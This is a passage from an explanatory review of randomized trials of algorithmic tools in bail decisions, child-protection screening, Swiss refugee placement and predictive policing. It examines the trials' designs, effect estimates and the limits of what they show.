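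A third of the preventable people have short records and two-thirds have long ones, so the score changes their rate of cash bail by ⅓ × (−12) + ⅔ × 12, or +4 points. Three-quarters of the safe people have short records, so their rate changes by ¾ × (−12) + ¼ × 12, or −6 points. Both changes are in the right direction. But only 90 of the 1,000 people are preventable, so the score prevents just 4% × 90, or 3.6, offenses per 1,000 people, even though it changed the rate of cash bail by 12 points for every kind of record.

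Imai and colleagues distinguished bail of up to $1,000 from larger amounts. They estimated that 67% of people would attend their hearings whatever the judge decided, 20% would miss one regardless, and the other 13% would attend only if bail were set high enough. They also estimated that more than 90% would not commit a violent crime whatever the judge decided. The score had little overall effect on decisions in any of the groups defined by missed hearings, or in the corresponding groups for new arrests.

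There was suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women in every stratum, which would mean that it did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones. Among men, it may have made decisions harsher for those at risk of violent crime but not for safe ones. The gap in decisions between men and women with the same risk widened, and the increase was significant for violent crime. The score had no significant effect on the racial gap among men, and there were too few women to analyze by race. The findings about women are based on 400 cases and a handful of violent offenses, so they are better treated as hypotheses for a larger trial.

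The assumption that the score affected outcomes only through bail is also doubtful. Imai and colleagues reasoned that arrested people would not care, and might not know, whether the judge had the score. But Greiner and colleagues report that the judge ordinarily mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision. In cases with a printout, pretrial staff also used the recommended level of supervision unless the judge had set one. In other cases, they used their own judgment. Supervision could have changed behavior, or made offenses easier to detect, even where bail stayed the same. This problem affects the estimates for strata but not the simple comparison of outcomes between the two groups, which includes all of the printout's effects.

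### The final results

The lab summarized the complete trial in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Judges' decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got signature bonds when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. Missed hearings, new arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

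Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, since people with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. But that comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the judge kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the score would look less informative than it was.

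Their second explanation is that bail rarely changed behavior. They estimate that bail would affect whether a person offends for only about 5% of people. This is lower than the 13% in the earlier analysis of missed hearings, which used less data and different bail categories. On either figure, even a perfect score could not have prevented much misconduct by improving bail decisions.

### The judge, the score and both together

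Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year data to compare decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Their framework, published in PNAS in 2025, treats each decision as a prediction of how a person would behave on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends or misses court, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The framework adds the two error rates together, giving false positives whatever weight the user chooses.

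A false positive here is a person given cash bail who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can count false positives directly because of selective labels, meaning that the data don't show how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But if cases are randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, we can estimate how the score changes the share of false positives. Apart from chance, the same share of people in both groups would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond and is recorded as behaving well, or gets cash bail and is a false positive. So if the share of people who get a signature bond and behave well is lower in the group with the score, the share of false positives must be higher by the same amount, again apart from chance.

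For example, the share of all cases with a signature bond and a missed hearing was 23.12% without the score and 23.31% with it, so false negatives rose by 0.19 percentage points. The share with a signature bond and no missed hearing fell from 51.64% to 51.05%, so false positives rose by 0.59 points. Total errors therefore rose by about 0.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.6 to 8.1). Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined estimator and likewise found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions for any of the outcomes.

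The score alone is harder to evaluate because no one in the trial received a decision made by the formula. But the formula's decisions could lead to different outcomes from the judge's only in cases where the two disagreed. In the group without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court recorded what they did. He also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved on one is unknown.

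Suppose 15 of the 195 committed a violent crime. The formula would have been right about those 15 and wrong about the other 180, which is 165 more errors than the judge. Even if it were right about all 89 unknown cases, it would have made 76 more errors than the judge. The framework calculates best and worst cases in this way and makes further use of the randomization to narrow the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed hearings and violent crime, decisions based on the score alone had significantly more errors than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge saw the score. Most of the additional errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have behaved well. They also tested a large language model on the same cases, and it did worse than the judge, although that result is from 2024 and may not hold for later models.

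This result may not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, in which an algorithm outperformed bail judges, because the simulation compared the two at the same jailing rate. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding alone, imposed it in 25%. The formula may have done worse than the judge because its cutoffs were too strict, even if its ranking of people was useful. A county could loosen the cutoffs without changing the PSA.

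The comparison also depends on how much weight each error gets. Few courts would count needless bail as equal to a violent crime, but under that weighting, giving everyone a signature bond would produce errors in fewer than 10% of cases and do much better than the judge. Imai and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were better than the recommendations unless an offense was treated as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision, which may well be the right weighting for violent crime.

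### How much the null result can rule out

A non-significant difference cannot establish Danser and colleagues' claim that the PSA "simply had no effect". Even if all 9,574 assessments entered the final comparison, the margin of error for new arrests would be about 1.8 percentage points either way. The result, 28% against 27%, is therefore compatible with a rise of nearly 3 points or a fall of nearly 1. The first-year data were much less precise, with an 80% chance of detecting a change in new arrests only if it was about 6 points or more.

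A much larger trial might not have helped. If the score changes 6 decisions in 100, and the bail decision affects misconduct for 5% of the people in those cases, the rate of misconduct can change by at most 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that would take roughly 350,000 cases in each group. The Dane County trial is good evidence that the PSA did not greatly reduce misconduct there, and any smaller benefit would probably be too small to justify looking for it. Better predictions could still be useful for decisions that have stronger effects than bail.

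The score could also add only so much, because the judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations before he saw them. Prosecutors already brought some criminal history to the hearing, and a public defender was normally there to respond. A court with less information might learn more from the same printout. The judge was free to ignore the recommendations, and even with the printout he departed from about a quarter of them, so the trial did not test a policy of requiring staff to follow a score.

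Hanson told the researchers that the PSA was the best tool he had and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes. He looked mainly at the score for missed hearings and the facts behind it, and gave less attention to the recommendation, on which Ben-Michael and colleagues based their comparison. He also said that he had become better at guessing withheld scores. If so, the hearings without a printout no longer quite matched the practice before the PSA, and the trial would understate the effect of introducing it.

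Because one judge made nearly all the decisions, the trial cannot show how much the effect varies between judges. However, its result is consistent with the broader literature. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and finds that these tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. This was seven months before the interim report and four years before the final summary.

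### The Iowa trials

Trials in other courts could have shown whether the Dane County result depended on its judge. The Access to Justice Lab began two in Iowa, one in Polk County in January 2018 and one in Linn County that July. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan for two years of randomization and then two years of follow-up. Polk County assigned cases by whether the booking number was odd or even. Linn County used a personal identification number instead, so that each person stayed in the same group after a new arrest.

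Iowa stopped using the PSA before either trial could finish. In 2018 Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed a provision that would have ended the state's pilot program that summer, but ordered the program to stop on December 31. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that stopping then would leave the Harvard researchers without the four years of data they needed. Reynolds said in her veto message that use of the PSA would be suspended until the pilot's data could be analyzed, but ending the pilot also stopped the collection of those data.

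The lab produced an early report in December 2018 at the foundation's request. It covered 4,266 completed cases in Polk County and 234 in Linn County. The differences between cases with and without the score were:

| | Polk County (95% interval) | Linn County (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, percentage points | 0.2 to 5.0 | −5.6 to 2.5 |
| New arrest for violent crime, percentage points | 0.2 to 1.6 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
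| Missed a hearing, percentage points | −0.5 to 1.8 | −0.9 to 2.6 |
| Days in jail before the case ended | −4.5 to −0.1 | −2.8 to 8.3 |

Taken at face value, the Polk County figures suggest that the PSA got people out of jail sooner and that more of them were then rearrested. Griffin and colleagues refused to draw that conclusion. Cases that close within months tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so they do not represent the rest. The lab had also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive, and had worked so quickly that it had to correct its first version within three weeks.

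The report shows that judges agreed with the PSA in 58% of cases in Polk County and 83% in Linn County. In Scott County, which used the PSA without a randomized trial, judges followed it 35% of the time in the first few months, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. Some of this variation may reflect differences in the release options each county's formula offered.

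A state law barred courts from using the PSA in pretrial hearings from July 1, 2019, until the legislature specifically authorized it. Bleeding Heartland, an Iowa politics site, reports that the state's largest bail bond company had hired lobbyists and that its owner had increased his own donations to Republican candidates, but the governor's staff did not answer questions about her reasons. The state director of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that wanted the program to continue, told the site that he had looked for data to justify extending it but had not found them in the Harvard study.

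## Randomized trials in child protection and refugee placement

In Dane County, the risk score could do little good because bail seldom changed how people behaved. Deciding whether to visit a child's home, or where to settle a refugee, may matter much more. Researchers reported better outcomes in two randomized trials of algorithms for child protection and one for refugee placement, but staff used the algorithms in quite different ways, and one of the outcomes is hard to interpret.

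### A risk score for calls about children

In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new calls to the child-protection hotline. They read out the allegation, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of calls, and many of the other families never learn that anyone called.

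In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a risk assessment helped these teams, in a trial of 4,681 children that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The software estimated each child's chance of entering foster care within two years and showed it as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. Most of the score's predictive power came from the household's earlier contacts with the agency, which staff could already look up. The score did not use the new allegation, so a child with no history could score low even when the caller described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

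The software randomly assigned each mother to have scores shown or withheld, and gave her children the same assignment. Children kept that assignment if someone called about them again, which was common, since the average child was the subject of slightly more than two calls. If the software had randomized each call separately, many children in the comparison group would have had a score shown on a later call, and the trial could not have tracked the effect for long. Grimon and Mills report that a trial in another agency, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), did randomize returning families again. The pandemic also disrupted that trial, and it had too little statistical power to detect effects on children.

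Teams in Colorado were free to ignore the score, and managers did not monitor its use. The teams still wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

### Hospital records as an outside outcome

Grimon and Mills used records from hospitals throughout Colorado to test whether children became safer. The agency's own records could not show this, because its visits affect what those records contain. They combined five counts into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, emergency visits that better care could have prevented, injuries inflicted on purpose, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They excluded visits in the first 30 days after the call, when an investigator might have sent the child to a doctor.

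Access to the score reduced hospital visits for injuries by 21% and the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations, while the share of families investigated stayed the same. For scale, children in the comparison group who entered foster care during the trial had an index about 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The effects of access are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the discussions in which nobody looked at the score.

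Hospital records could understate harm if parents who fear another report stop taking injured children to the hospital. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in total hospital visits, or in visits for cancer or COVID-19, which have little to do with maltreatment. Parents might still have avoided the hospital only when an injury looked suspicious. But the score did not raise the number of investigations, so it gave families as a whole no new reason for fear.

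The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills estimated that injury visits fell by 29%, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%. Diagnoses of maltreatment, the most direct of the five measures, hardly changed in that draft, but there were only about 13 for every 1,000 children in the comparison group, too few to detect even a large effect. The hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills added this restriction after registering their plan, though they report that the main results hold for the full sample.

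About a third of the children whom the software randomized never entered the analysis. Most of these exclusions are harmless because they depend on facts fixed before any team met, such as having a sibling already in the trial. But Grimon and Mills also dropped 481 children because faults in the process had changed, or might have changed, their assignment. The remaining children had similar recorded characteristics in both groups, which suggests the comparison is still fair.

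### How the teams used the score

Teams with the score investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as teams without it. The improvement seems to have come from choosing better which children to investigate among those with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills infer this from the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment gave both groups the same average level of danger at the start. If the uninvestigated children in one group later suffer less harm, that group's teams probably left safer children uninvestigated. In the earlier draft, the harm index of uninvestigated children was 0.074 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did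 not.

A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about 4 points more likely to use words about timing such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history, so staff could give more attention to what had changed and how the new allegation fitted in. Consistent with this, the reduction in harm was concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty.

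The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Grimon and Mills had not planned to analyze the notes, and chose these groups of words after two standard methods of text analysis found no pattern. They also cannot rule out that seeing any number, high or low, prompted staff to think harder about the family's history.

The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, partly because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well it could have done alone at best, using assumptions that favored it and a range of guesses about how much an investigation helps a child. Under realistic guesses, teams with the score did slightly better than this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

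They also considered a rule requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20. When teams lacked the score, uninvestigated children at that level later suffered far more harm than average, so the rule might have helped. When teams had the score, most of this excess harm disappeared, and the rule would have increased investigations by a fifth with little benefit.

The score appeared to reduce a racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children, even though the software learned from the agency's past decisions and could have reinforced racial bias. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed,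 but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Northampton County and the trouble with later referrals

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of giving a risk score to supervisors who decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. The evaluation covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

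Supervisors in Northampton used the risk score more as people usually expect, doing more for the children with the highest scores. The Colorado teams carried out the same number of investigations and did not simply follow the scores, so their result is better evidence about targeting. In Northampton, some of the fall in referrals may have come from choosing the right children and some from doing more, which an agency could do without a score.

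Later referrals are also a doubtful measure of safety. Foster care can reduce them, just as jail reduces rearrests, because a child who has left home is unlikely to be the subject of a new call about that home. Suppose that without the score, supervisors place 10 of 100 high-risk children in foster care, and 40% of the 90 who stay home are referred again, for a total of 36. With the score, supervisors place 20 children, and 40% of the other 80 are referred again, for a total of 32. Later referrals have fallen by 11%, although no home has become safer. The 10 additional children in foster care may be better off there, but the referral count cannot show whether they are.

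But services can also increase referrals by bringing families into contact with professionals who must report suspected abuse. In the Colorado county, these professionals, including teachers, police and medical staff, made about three-quarters of the calls. If services made abuse easier to detect in Northampton, the true fall in maltreatment could be larger than the fall in referrals.

The choice of outcome mattered in Colorado. In the earlier draft, repeat referrals fell by only about 5%, which could easily be chance, so a study that relied on them would have found no clear benefit. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that it stopped using its own risk score to predict repeat referrals, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. The same objection applies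 to using repeat referrals to judge a score. Hospital records for the Northampton children would be a better test of whether they became safer.

### Matching refugees to Swiss cantons

Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons, or regions, roughly in proportion to population. Zurich takes 17.9% of them and Appenzell Innerrhoden 0.2%. Officers at the State Secretariat for Migration assign people to cantons using written records, without meeting them, and consider refugees' wishes only in narrow circumstances, such as when they have close family ties. The choice of canton can have lasting effects. Earlier Swiss research found that refugees were more than twice as likely to work if they were placed on the side of the French–German language border where people spoke a language they knew.

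*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, software that predicts how much each refugee would work in each canton and recommends a placement. The software used basic facts such as age, sex, nationality, native language and family size. The government's register did not include education, work experience or knowledge of the local language, all of which would probably have improved the predictions.

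From January 2020 to June 2023, the placement software randomly assigned each case (a person or family) to one of two procedures. In one, GeoMatch chose the recommended canton. In the other, a random draw from the available places stood in for the usual practice. Officers saw all recommendations in the same format and could override any of them. Neither they nor the refugees were told which procedure had been used. The main analysis covers 2,000 cases and measures employment from employers' reports to the register, so an officer's opinion of a placement could not affect the outcome data.

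### Mirrored quotas

Each canton had a limited number of places, which could have biased the comparison. If both groups had drawn on the same places, GeoMatch could have filled those in cantons with plenty of jobs and left the comparison group with the rest.

Suppose a strong canton and a weak one have ten places each, and any refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in the strong canton and 20% in the weak one. The algorithm sends eight of its ten refugees to the strong canton, which leaves two places there for the ten refugees in the comparison group. Expected employment is 28% in the algorithm's group and 22% in the other, a gap of 6 percentage points. Yet the algorithm has not raised total employment, because an average of five of the 20 refugees find work however officials fill the places.

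Mirrored quotas prevent this error. The trial split each canton's places into two identical sets, one for each group, and balanced the main nationalities in the same way. In the example, each group would get five places in each canton and the gap would disappear. GeoMatch could then raise employment only by improving the match between people and places. In the actual trial, the two groups' shares of placements differed by less than 1 percentage point in every canton.

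This protection limited GeoMatch to half of the places. Uri, for example, receives about 4 of every 1,000 refugees, so GeoMatch had about four places there in more than three years. A full rollout would offer more possible matches and might produce larger gains. Even with mirrored quotas, refugees from the two groups could compete for the same jobs in a canton, but this probably had little effect because the 2,000 cases were spread over the country and several years.

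### The effect of access and the effect on compliers

In the comparison group, adults worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years after placement. Access to GeoMatch's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.8 months of work per adult. This is the intention-to-treat effect, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points.

The complier effect is the average effect on cases whose placement depended on the assignment. Here, compliers are those who would go to the canton GeoMatch recommends if assigned to GeoMatch, and somewhere else if not. To estimate it, Bansak and colleagues also calculated what GeoMatch would have recommended for the comparison group. Officers placed 96.5% of the GeoMatch group in the recommended canton, and 8.5% of the comparison group went there by chance. After adjustment for the cases' characteristics, assignment to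 GeoMatch raised the share by 88.2 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore about

2.19 / 0.882 = 2.5 percentage points.

This division assumes that the assignment affects employment only by changing whether someone goes to GeoMatch's recommended canton. An override could violate that assumption. Suppose GeoMatch recommends canton A, but the officer sends the refugee to B, and the same refugee would have gone to C in the comparison group. The refugee may have better prospects in B than in C, even though neither placement follows GeoMatch. Officers overrode about 3% of recommendations, often for family or medical reasons that would have led to the same canton in either group, so any error is likely to be small. An agency deciding whether to adopt GeoMatch would still do better to use the 2.2-point figure, since overrides and chance matches would also occur in normal use.

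Bansak and colleagues estimate that each additional month of work is worth 1,950 Swiss francs to the government. Running costs are 50 francs per adult. On their central estimate, the benefit is about 27 times the running costs, excluding development costs. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the benefit is only about 35 francs per adult, less than the running costs.

### The pandemic and the registered plan

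Some of the trial's most striking results were not in the plan that the researchers registered in March 2023. They wrote the plan three years after the trial began, but before they received any employment data.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) | Yes |
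| Same, placed in 2021–2023 | 22.0% | +2.7 (0.39 to 5.03) | No |
| Same, placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 (1.11 to 6.68) | No |
| Any adult in the case worked at some point | 60.9% | +2.3 (−1.61 to 6.13) | Yes |
| Any adult in the case employed at 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.10 to 9.25) | No |
| Any adult held a single job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 (1.50 to 9.64) | No |

In their plan, the researchers warned that the pandemic could weaken predictions based on earlier data, but they did not specify a comparison between people placed in different years. They therefore chose where to divide the cases after they could see the outcomes. This choice changes the estimated effect, which is 2.7 points if only 2020 is left out and 3.9 if 2021 is left out as well. The difference between the later and earlier years is significant at the 5% level when adjusted for the cases' characteristics (p =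 0.039) but not when unadjusted (p = 0.070).

There is still a good case for the pandemic explanation. Many refugees find their first jobs in restaurants and hotels, which closed or cut hiring. The developers retrained GeoMatch about every three months, but each training example needed three years of employment data, so the software could not adapt to the pandemic while it was happening. In 2020 and 2021, GeoMatch's rankings barely distinguished among the cantons it recommended most often. Refugees placed from 2022 onward did better in the cantons it ranked higher. The 3.9-point figure is a reasonable guess for a stable labor market, but the 2.2-point figure has stronger support.

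The effect on employment at 36 months also calls for some caution, although it could plausibly grow over time. Adults in the comparison group worked in only 7% of the months in their first year, so even a much better placement was unlikely to show a benefit at first.

### How the trial compares with earlier backtests

Before the trial, the evidence for GeoMatch came from backtests, which use historical data to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had made past placements. In a backtest published in 2018, better matching raised the predicted third-year employment rate of refugees who arrived in Switzerland in 2013 from 15% to 26%. The most comparable result in the trial is an increase of 4.6 percentage points in individual employment at 36 months (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.5), a little over two-fifths of the predicted 11-point gain.

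The two figures describe different policies. The backtest could send more people of one nationality to cantons where that group did well, which the trial's quotas largely prevented. It also assigned a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas GeoMatch had to place each case without data on later arrivals. The deployed software also had less information about each person.

Bansak and colleagues also predicted the gain from the placements officers actually made. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, they predicted a gain of 3.0 percentage points in months employed, close to the 3.9 they observed. For people placed during the pandemic, the model also predicted a gain, but there was no clear sign of one. Backtests may therefore be useful when they match the rules of the real system and conditions stay much the same, but an agency cannot know beforehand whether conditions will change.

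### Why staff followed some algorithms and ignored others

In the earlier Swiss trial in employment offices, Behncke and colleagues also calculated recommendations for jobseekers whose caseworkers could not see them. The caseworker's choice matched the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, whether or not the caseworker had access to it. GeoMatch, by contrast, raised the equivalent figure from 8.5% to 96.5%. The employment trial could not estimate a complier effect on this measure, because the calculation divides by the difference in match rates between the two groups, which was zero.

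Behncke and colleagues randomized caseworkers instead of individual jobseekers because they feared that a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients would apply what she learned to others, or would use the software less. They therefore had 283 caseworkers to compare instead of 35,390 jobseekers, and 2,263 jobseekers later moved between caseworkers with and without access to the software. In the Colorado trial, the same teams saw some scores but not others. Learning from the scores they saw could have helped children in the comparison group and made the measured effect too small, but Grimon and Mills found no sign of this.

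After the employment trial, Behncke and colleagues concluded that a system is unlikely to work if staff have complete discretion and no incentive to follow it. But the Colorado teams used the score without such an incentive. One possible reason is that the Colorado score summarized records without recommending a decision, while the Swiss software recommended specific programs. The Swiss software also predicted months of stable work in the next year, but caseworkers often had other goals. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, only 25% of Swiss caseworkers named a rapid return to work as their main goal, and 40% named improving the client's personal situation.

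Placement officers had less reason to object to GeoMatch. They had not met the refugees, and their usual procedure did not try to predict employment. They also followed 97% of the recommendations that came from the random draw, so their compliance does not show that they trusted the algorithm. Because the officers were blinded, the trial cannot show how they would react to a recommendation they knew came from an algorithm.

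GeoMatch was also compared with random placement, which is easier to outperform than an expert who knows the client. But the employment offices may have had similar room for improvement, since Behncke and colleagues cite earlier Swiss studies in which caseworkers seemed no better than chance at choosing programs.

If an agency makes recommendations binding, staff can't ignore them, but evaluators then need to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the services it assigns. Since 1994, US states have ranked people claiming unemployment benefits by how likely they are to use up those benefits, and have automatically referred those at highest risk to job-search services. Behncke and colleagues report that a study using random assignment in Kentucky found a 2.2-week reduction in time on benefits. That figure does not show whether the ranking picked the right people, because the services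 might have helped others just as much. A pilot in Michigan tested the ranking more directly by comparing targeted referrals with random ones, and its evaluation suggested that targeting was a cost-effective way to improve employment.

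## Randomized trials of predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, but only police officers can act on the forecasts. A trial can therefore test whether the software picks better places to patrol than a crime analyst would, whether extra patrols in those places reduce crime, or whether adopting the software and the patrols together reduces crime compared with a police force's usual practice. Trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh each tested a different combination of these. The software forecast crime better than analysts did in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, but none of the four trials clearly showed that using the software reduced a city's crime.

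### Forecasts against analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published in 2015, tested the kind of algorithm behind PredPol, the program that Atlanta's police piloted in 2013. It divides a police division into boxes 150 meters on each side. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where the sum runs over the past crimes in that box and t_i is the time of each one. The background rate μ_n is high in a box that had many crimes over the past 365 days. Each crime also raises the rate for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the number of further crimes that one crime triggers on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. For example, if θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 crimes per day to the box's rate at first, and this addition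 halves about every seven days. The software shows police the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

Mohler and colleagues compared the software with analysts in silent tests, in which officers did not act on the forecasts being scored. In Kent, officers saw neither the software's boxes nor the analysts' during the 58-day test in early 2013. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers used either the software's map or the analyst's each day, and the researchers scored the map that officers did not have.

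| Area | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The software did better in all three areas, although one analyst covered both Kent areas, so the comparison involved only two analysts. It also saved labor, since the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing boxes and the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two.

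The software may have outperformed the analysts mainly because it used a longer record of past crime. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, compared with 27% of the analyst's. After 30 days, 62% of the software's boxes were still there, compared with 3% of the analyst's. The analyst followed the latest crimes, while the software mostly selected places with chronic problems. Maps of the previous seven days' crime did about as well as the analysts, but Mohler and colleagues did not report a test of the software against a simple map of the same 365 days of crime it used.

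*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) compared ten forecasting methods, including neural networks and two aftershock models, using three years of records from Pittsburgh. A 12-month average of violent crime in each grid square captured the most crime within the small area that police could realistically patrol, and the simpler aftershock model did worst. This result may not apply to Los Angeles, where the targets were burglary and car theft, because aftershocks may matter more for those crimes. Still, it suggests that a year-long average is a fairer baseline for the software than an analyst with a map of last week's crimes.

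Software can predict more crime than an analyst and still be wrong nearly all the time. In Southwest, the software predicted twice as much crime as the analyst, but only about one in 100 of its boxes had a crime. It named 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or 4,680 in all, and 46 crimes occurred in them. The R Street Institute cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's renamed successor made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Almost none matched a reported crime. A low hit rate is normal for such small areas and short periods, and it does not show whether another method would have done better.

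### Randomizing days in Los Angeles

The field trial covered three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and an analyst separately drew up maps for the division, and officers received one or the other at random. The maps looked identical apart from the positions of the boxes, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Commanders asked officers to spend their free time in the boxes and left the tactics to them. The trial produced 510 days of data, counting each division separately.

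When a trial randomizes days, the same officers police the same streets under both conditions. If a city randomizes districts instead, lasting differences between them can hide the effect of the software. But when days are randomized, one day's patrols may affect the next day's crime. Suppose that patrolling with the software's map instead of the analyst's prevents three more crimes that day and one more the next. About half of the days of each kind follow a software day, so this carryover lowers both averages by half a crime, and the trial measures an effect of three. A division that used the software every day would prevent four more crimes a day than one that always used the analyst's map. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol fades within about two hours. If so, the trial missed little of the software's effect.

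The published counts of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles allow a direct comparison:

| Division | Days with the software's map | Days with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 crimes in 62 days (5.6 a day) | 347 crimes in 62 days (5.6 a day) |
| North Hollywood | 611 crimes in 70 days (8.7 a day) | 732 crimes in 82 days (8.9 a day) |
| Southwest | 981 crimes in 117 days (8.4 a day) | 986 crimes in 117 days (8.4 a day) |

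Crime per day was about 1% lower with the software's map than with the analyst's. If the counts vary only as much as independent random events would, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower to 5% higher. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the only effect on crime that the random assignment directly supports.

These counts have two strengths. They come mostly from victims' reports rather than patrols, and they cover whole divisions, so they include crime that officers merely pushed out of a box into a nearby street. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for crime that moves to another place or time in response to policing.

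### Where the 7.4% comes from

The trial's best-known result is that patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues based this figure only on the days with the software's map, not on a comparison with the other days. They related the number of crimes in a division to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. Each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (95% interval 0.14 to 1.82). At the average amount of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per week, or 7.4% of the 58 that their model predicts with no patrol in the boxes.

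Random assignment made software days comparable with analyst days, but it did not make heavily patrolled days comparable with lightly patrolled ones, because patrol time was not randomized. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. On a busy day they would have had less free time and there would probably have been more crime, so patrol time and crime could move in opposite directions even if patrols prevented nothing. Patrol time also rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, so if crime fell over the same months for other reasons, the model's estimate of the patrols' effect would include that fall.

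On days with the analyst's map, 1,000 minutes of patrol were associated with only 0.47 fewer crimes, which was not statistically significant. The difference between this estimate and the one for days with the software's map is 0.51 crimes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. Mohler and colleagues nevertheless treat the contrast between the two estimates as evidence for the software.

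The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the silent test in Southwest, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's crime. Preventing all of those crimes would still not have reduced crime by 7.4%, so many of the prevented crimes would have to be outside the boxes. This could happen if, as Mohler and colleagues suggest, an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours, but busy days are a simpler explanation.

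Even if the 7.4% figure were right, it would measure the effect of patrolling the boxes compared with not patrolling them. Los Angeles already had analysts who could direct officers. On the same basis, the paper projects savings of $17 million a year from the software and about $8 million from the analysts' maps, so by these estimates roughly half of the benefit would be available without the software.

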